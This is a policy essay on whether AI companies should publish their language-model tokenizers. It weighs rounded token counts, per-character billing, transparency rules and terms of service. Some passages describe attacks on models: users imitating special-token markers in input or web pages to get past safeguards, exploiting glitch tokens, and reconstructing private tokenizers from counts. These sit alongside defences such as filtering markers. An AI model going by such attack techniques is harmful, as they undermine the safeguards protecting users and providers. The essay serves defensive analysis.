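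Rounding token counts might hardly affect a large customer's bill. Suppose a company rounds each request to the nearest 100 tokens, and a customer sends 1,000 requests of varied lengths. Each count is off by up to 50 tokens, but the errors mostly cancel out, so the total is typically off by about 900 tokens, or about half a cent at $5 per million input tokens. If every request contained 60 tokens, however, each would be billed as 100, and the bill would rise by 67%.

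A company that rounds the token counts it displays would also have to bill by the rounded counts, because an exact invoice would reveal the true total. Any reseller of the model would have to round too.

### Charging by the character

Artola Velasco and colleagues propose charging by the character as a remedy for overstated token counts when companies don't want to reveal how their models generate text.

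The argument requires that a company earn the same amount for a given reply however it reports the reply's split into tokens. It also assumes that the vocabulary contains every single character as a token, so the company could report "Damascus" as eight one-letter tokens. For that report to earn the same as the true split, "Dam" and "ascus", the price of each token must equal the sum of the prices of its characters. If every character costs one unit, "Dam" costs three units and "ascus" costs five, and any split of the word costs eight.

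If a company charges by the character, customers can check the bill for visible text themselves, so the company doesn't need to report token counts. But customers can't count the characters in hidden reasoning, and the company could still earn more by making its model wordier.

To convert its prices to a per-character rate, a company would multiply the price per token by the average number of tokens per character in its replies. At $25 per million tokens and an average of 0.25 tokens per character, the new price would be $6.25 per million characters. The company's average profit margin would stay about the same, but the margin on individual replies would vary. Suppose it costs the company $15 to generate a million tokens. If those tokens contain four characters each, they bring in $25 and the company makes $10. If they contain one character each, they bring in $6.25 and the company loses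 $8.75.

Artola Velasco and colleagues tested this on a small Llama model's replies to 600 prompts in several languages. The middle column of the table follows from their pricing rule.

| Profit margin when charging by the token | A reply loses money if its tokens per character exceed the average by a factor of | Share of replies that lost money |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 7.6% |
| 40% | 1.67 | 6.7% |
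| 60% | 2.5 | 5.9% |

Higher margins barely reduced the share of unprofitable replies, because most of them had more than 2.5 times the average number of tokens per character. These replies were typically in languages other than English.

A single price per character would therefore move the cost of inefficient tokenization from customers to the company. It would also create new price differences between languages. Chinese, for example, expresses the same content in far fewer characters than English, so customers writing in Chinese would pay much less even where the computing cost is similar. The company could set different prices for different characters, which the argument above allows, but this would complicate its price list and make some languages more expensive again.

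Charging by the character would also change who pays when a new tokenizer needs more tokens for the same text, as Claude Opus 4.7's did. Anthropic would have had to absorb the extra cost or raise its listed price. Artola Velasco and colleagues point out that companies would have a stronger incentive to develop tokenizers that fit more text into each token.

However, the input limit would still leak information if the company kept measuring it in tokens. A limit in characters would avoid this but waste space. Suppose a model accepts 200,000 tokens, which is about 800,000 characters of English. Text with one token per character would reach that limit at 200,000 characters, so the company would have to set the character limit there, and English text could use only about a quarter of the space.

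Neither rounding nor charging by the character would do anything about existing reconstructions. Either change could protect only a future tokenizer.

### Protections that work whatever the company publishes

Some measures reduce what attackers gain from knowing the tokenizer, v, whether or not it is public.

To stop users from imitating special tokens, a company can delete the text of the markers from user input or split it into ordinary tokens. Splitting is the weaker measure, because marker text still helped attackers in the earlier tests after it was split. But deletion damages legitimate text, such as a programmer's question about a message template, and it misses misspelled markers. The company has to apply either measure to web pages and tool results as well as to the user's messages.

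Companies can also test for glitch tokens before release. At the rates Land and Bartolo found in open models, a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens would contain 200 to 2,000 glitch tokens. Fixing or blocking them would make a list of rare tokens much less useful to attackers.

A company can prevent some glitch tokens by removing usernames, email addresses and machine-generated logs from the tokenizer's training text. It has to do this before it trains the model. Training the tokenizer on the same filtered text as the model would also help, but a published tokenizer would then reveal more about the model's training data.

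Padding streamed replies to hinder eavesdroppers adds little data. Adding an average of 16 bytes to each of 500 pieces would make a reply 8 kilobytes longer. But padding doesn't hide token boundaries from customers, who can decrypt the reply and ignore the extra text. To hide the boundaries from them too, the company has to send several tokens in each piece.

### Legal and transparency requirements

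Article 53 and Annexes XI and XII of the EU AI Act require companies to document their general-purpose AI models for regulators and for downstream providers, the businesses that build those models into their own products. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives companies a voluntary way to meet these requirements.

Neither the list of information for downstream providers nor the code's standard form names the tokenizer. The list, in the European Commission's *Annex 12*, includes the model's architecture, its number of parameters, and the format and maximum size of its inputs and outputs. The code's *Model Documentation Form* mentions tokenizing only as an example of how a company might process its training data. The form gives tokens as an example of a unit for measuring the amount of data, but companies don't have to say which tokenizer produces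 them. Companies also list the software customers need to use the model, but one that offers its model through an API could probably leave out the tokenizer, because it runs the tokenizer on its own servers.

Even if a company's answers on the form described its tokenizer, the public might not see them. Companies give downstream providers their part of the form without being asked, but the EU's AI Office and national authorities have to request theirs and keep it confidential. Companies also have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

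*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), part of an annual assessment by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. These indicators also don't mention the tokenizer in their names or short definitions. Google and OpenAI scored zero for information about the model itself, although both had published tokenizers. Anthropic earned one of the four available points without publishing a tokenizer. A high score is therefore poor evidence that a company discloses its tokenizer.

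OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all scored zero in the index for describing the properties of their training data, including the mixture of languages. A published tokenizer's merge list would provide some evidence about that mixture, though only for the tokenizer's training text. All three companies have signed the EU's code, according to Wan and colleagues, so their different policies on tokenizers reflect their own choices more than differences in what they have agreed to disclose.

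### Terms of service and good-faith research

Companies' terms of service restrict reverse engineering without naming the tokenizer in the relevant clauses. OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement bars customers from reverse engineering "any aspect of the Services". Customers who break this rule lose the agreement's protection against claims for indirect losses, such as lost profits. An earlier version, OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023), was more specific and banned "model extraction or stealing attacks" and attempts to discover the service's underlying components. These rules matter less for the tokenizers OpenAI has published, because anyone can download them.

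Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers to "reverse engineer or duplicate the Services" or to help anyone else do so. Its consumer terms also ban reverse engineering, except where the law doesn't allow such a ban.

It is unclear whether reconstructing a tokenizer from token counts breaks these rules. A developer who stores the counts Anthropic provides to predict costs is using them as intended, but combining millions of them into a substitute for the private tokenizer file looks more like reverse engineering. There seem to be no public reports of a company enforcing its terms against someone for reconstructing a tokenizer.

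The bans on reverse engineering in OpenAI's agreement and Anthropic's commercial terms have no exception for good-faith research. Researchers can ask for permission, as Carlini's team did before measuring the width of OpenAI's models. OpenAI's *Terms & policies* lists a policy on reporting vulnerabilities that defines good faith. But someone who reconstructs a tokenizer to compare languages or predict bills isn't necessarily reporting a vulnerability, so that policy might not protect them.

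One indicator in the transparency index is whether a company discloses its policy on legal action against good-faith outside evaluators. It is one of seven indicators on monitoring after release, of which OpenAI met five, Anthropic four and Google three. The seven also include topics such as bug bounties and incident reports, so these totals don't show how each company treats researchers.

Vague terms probably deter honest researchers more than attackers. A university researcher has an employer and a public reputation to consider, while someone planning to misuse a model already intends to break its terms. Someone who downloads a tokenizer that another person reconstructed may never have agreed to the terms.

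### The arguments for withholding and publishing

The best case for withholding a tokenizer is that a company can always publish it later but can't undo publication. Nobody knows which attacks people will discover while a model is in use, and developers did not anticipate glitch tokens, for example. Customers can get token counts, and if necessary token boundaries, from an endpoint. Publishing would therefore remove a small obstacle to attackers for little benefit.

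The best reply to the case for withholding a tokenizer is that public reconstructions have already removed much of the obstacle to attackers. The parts still secret are mainly rare tokens, special tokens and any merge list, and a company can make the first two much less useful to attackers by fixing glitch tokens and filtering input. OpenAI's experience is also reassuring. It published its tokenizers from GPT-2 to the GPT-5 series, and the clearest weakness that outsiders found with them was glitch tokens, which OpenAI could have looked for itself. Withholding a tokenizer can also keep a model out of outside research, as when Arimbur's comparison of Indian languages omitted Claude.

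The best argument for publishing a tokenizer is that secrecy hinders honest users more than attackers. An attacker may need only a few strings and can tolerate mistakes. But a customer disputing a bill or a researcher comparing languages needs a source that others will accept, and an unofficial reconstruction with estimated token boundaries is weak evidence.

Wan and colleagues make a related argument about disclosing the measures companies use to prevent theft of their model weights. Eight of the 13 companies describe these measures. The eight include Anthropic and Google, which have cited security as a reason for not disclosing other information. Wan and colleagues believe that this level of disclosure reduces security little or not at all. The comparison has limits, because a general description of security measures gives an attacker much less detail than a complete tokenizer does.

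The best argument against publishing a tokenizer is that a tokenizing endpoint would give honest users an official source without revealing the whole vocabulary. The company may also have good commercial reasons to hide its data mixture. This argument supports an endpoint like Google's, but it doesn't justify reporting only token counts, as Anthropic does, unless token boundaries themselves would help attackers.

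### When each policy would be right

| Policy | What would have to be true |
|---|---|
| Publish everything | The company has dealt with glitch tokens and private identifiers, its safeguards work even if attackers know the special tokens, and it accepts what the file reveals about its data |
| Publish the vocabulary without the merge list | Competitors are a greater concern than attackers, and customers can get token counts elsewhere |
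| Offer a tokenizing endpoint | Users need token boundaries, but the full vocabulary contains tokens that are still risky or private |
| Report exact counts only | Official boundaries would help attackers considerably more than counts do, and few users need them |
| Report rounded counts | Exact counts make a serious attack possible, no good reconstruction exists yet, and rounding would delay one for much of the tokenizer's life |
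| Charge by the character and report no tokens | Preventing overcharging or hiding counts is worth the uneven profits, and the company can also deal with the leak through the input limit |

Outsiders can't check all of these conditions. They don't know how many glitch tokens Claude has, for example, or whether its vocabulary contains private identifiers. Anthropic could search for both and publish the totals without publishing the tokenizer.
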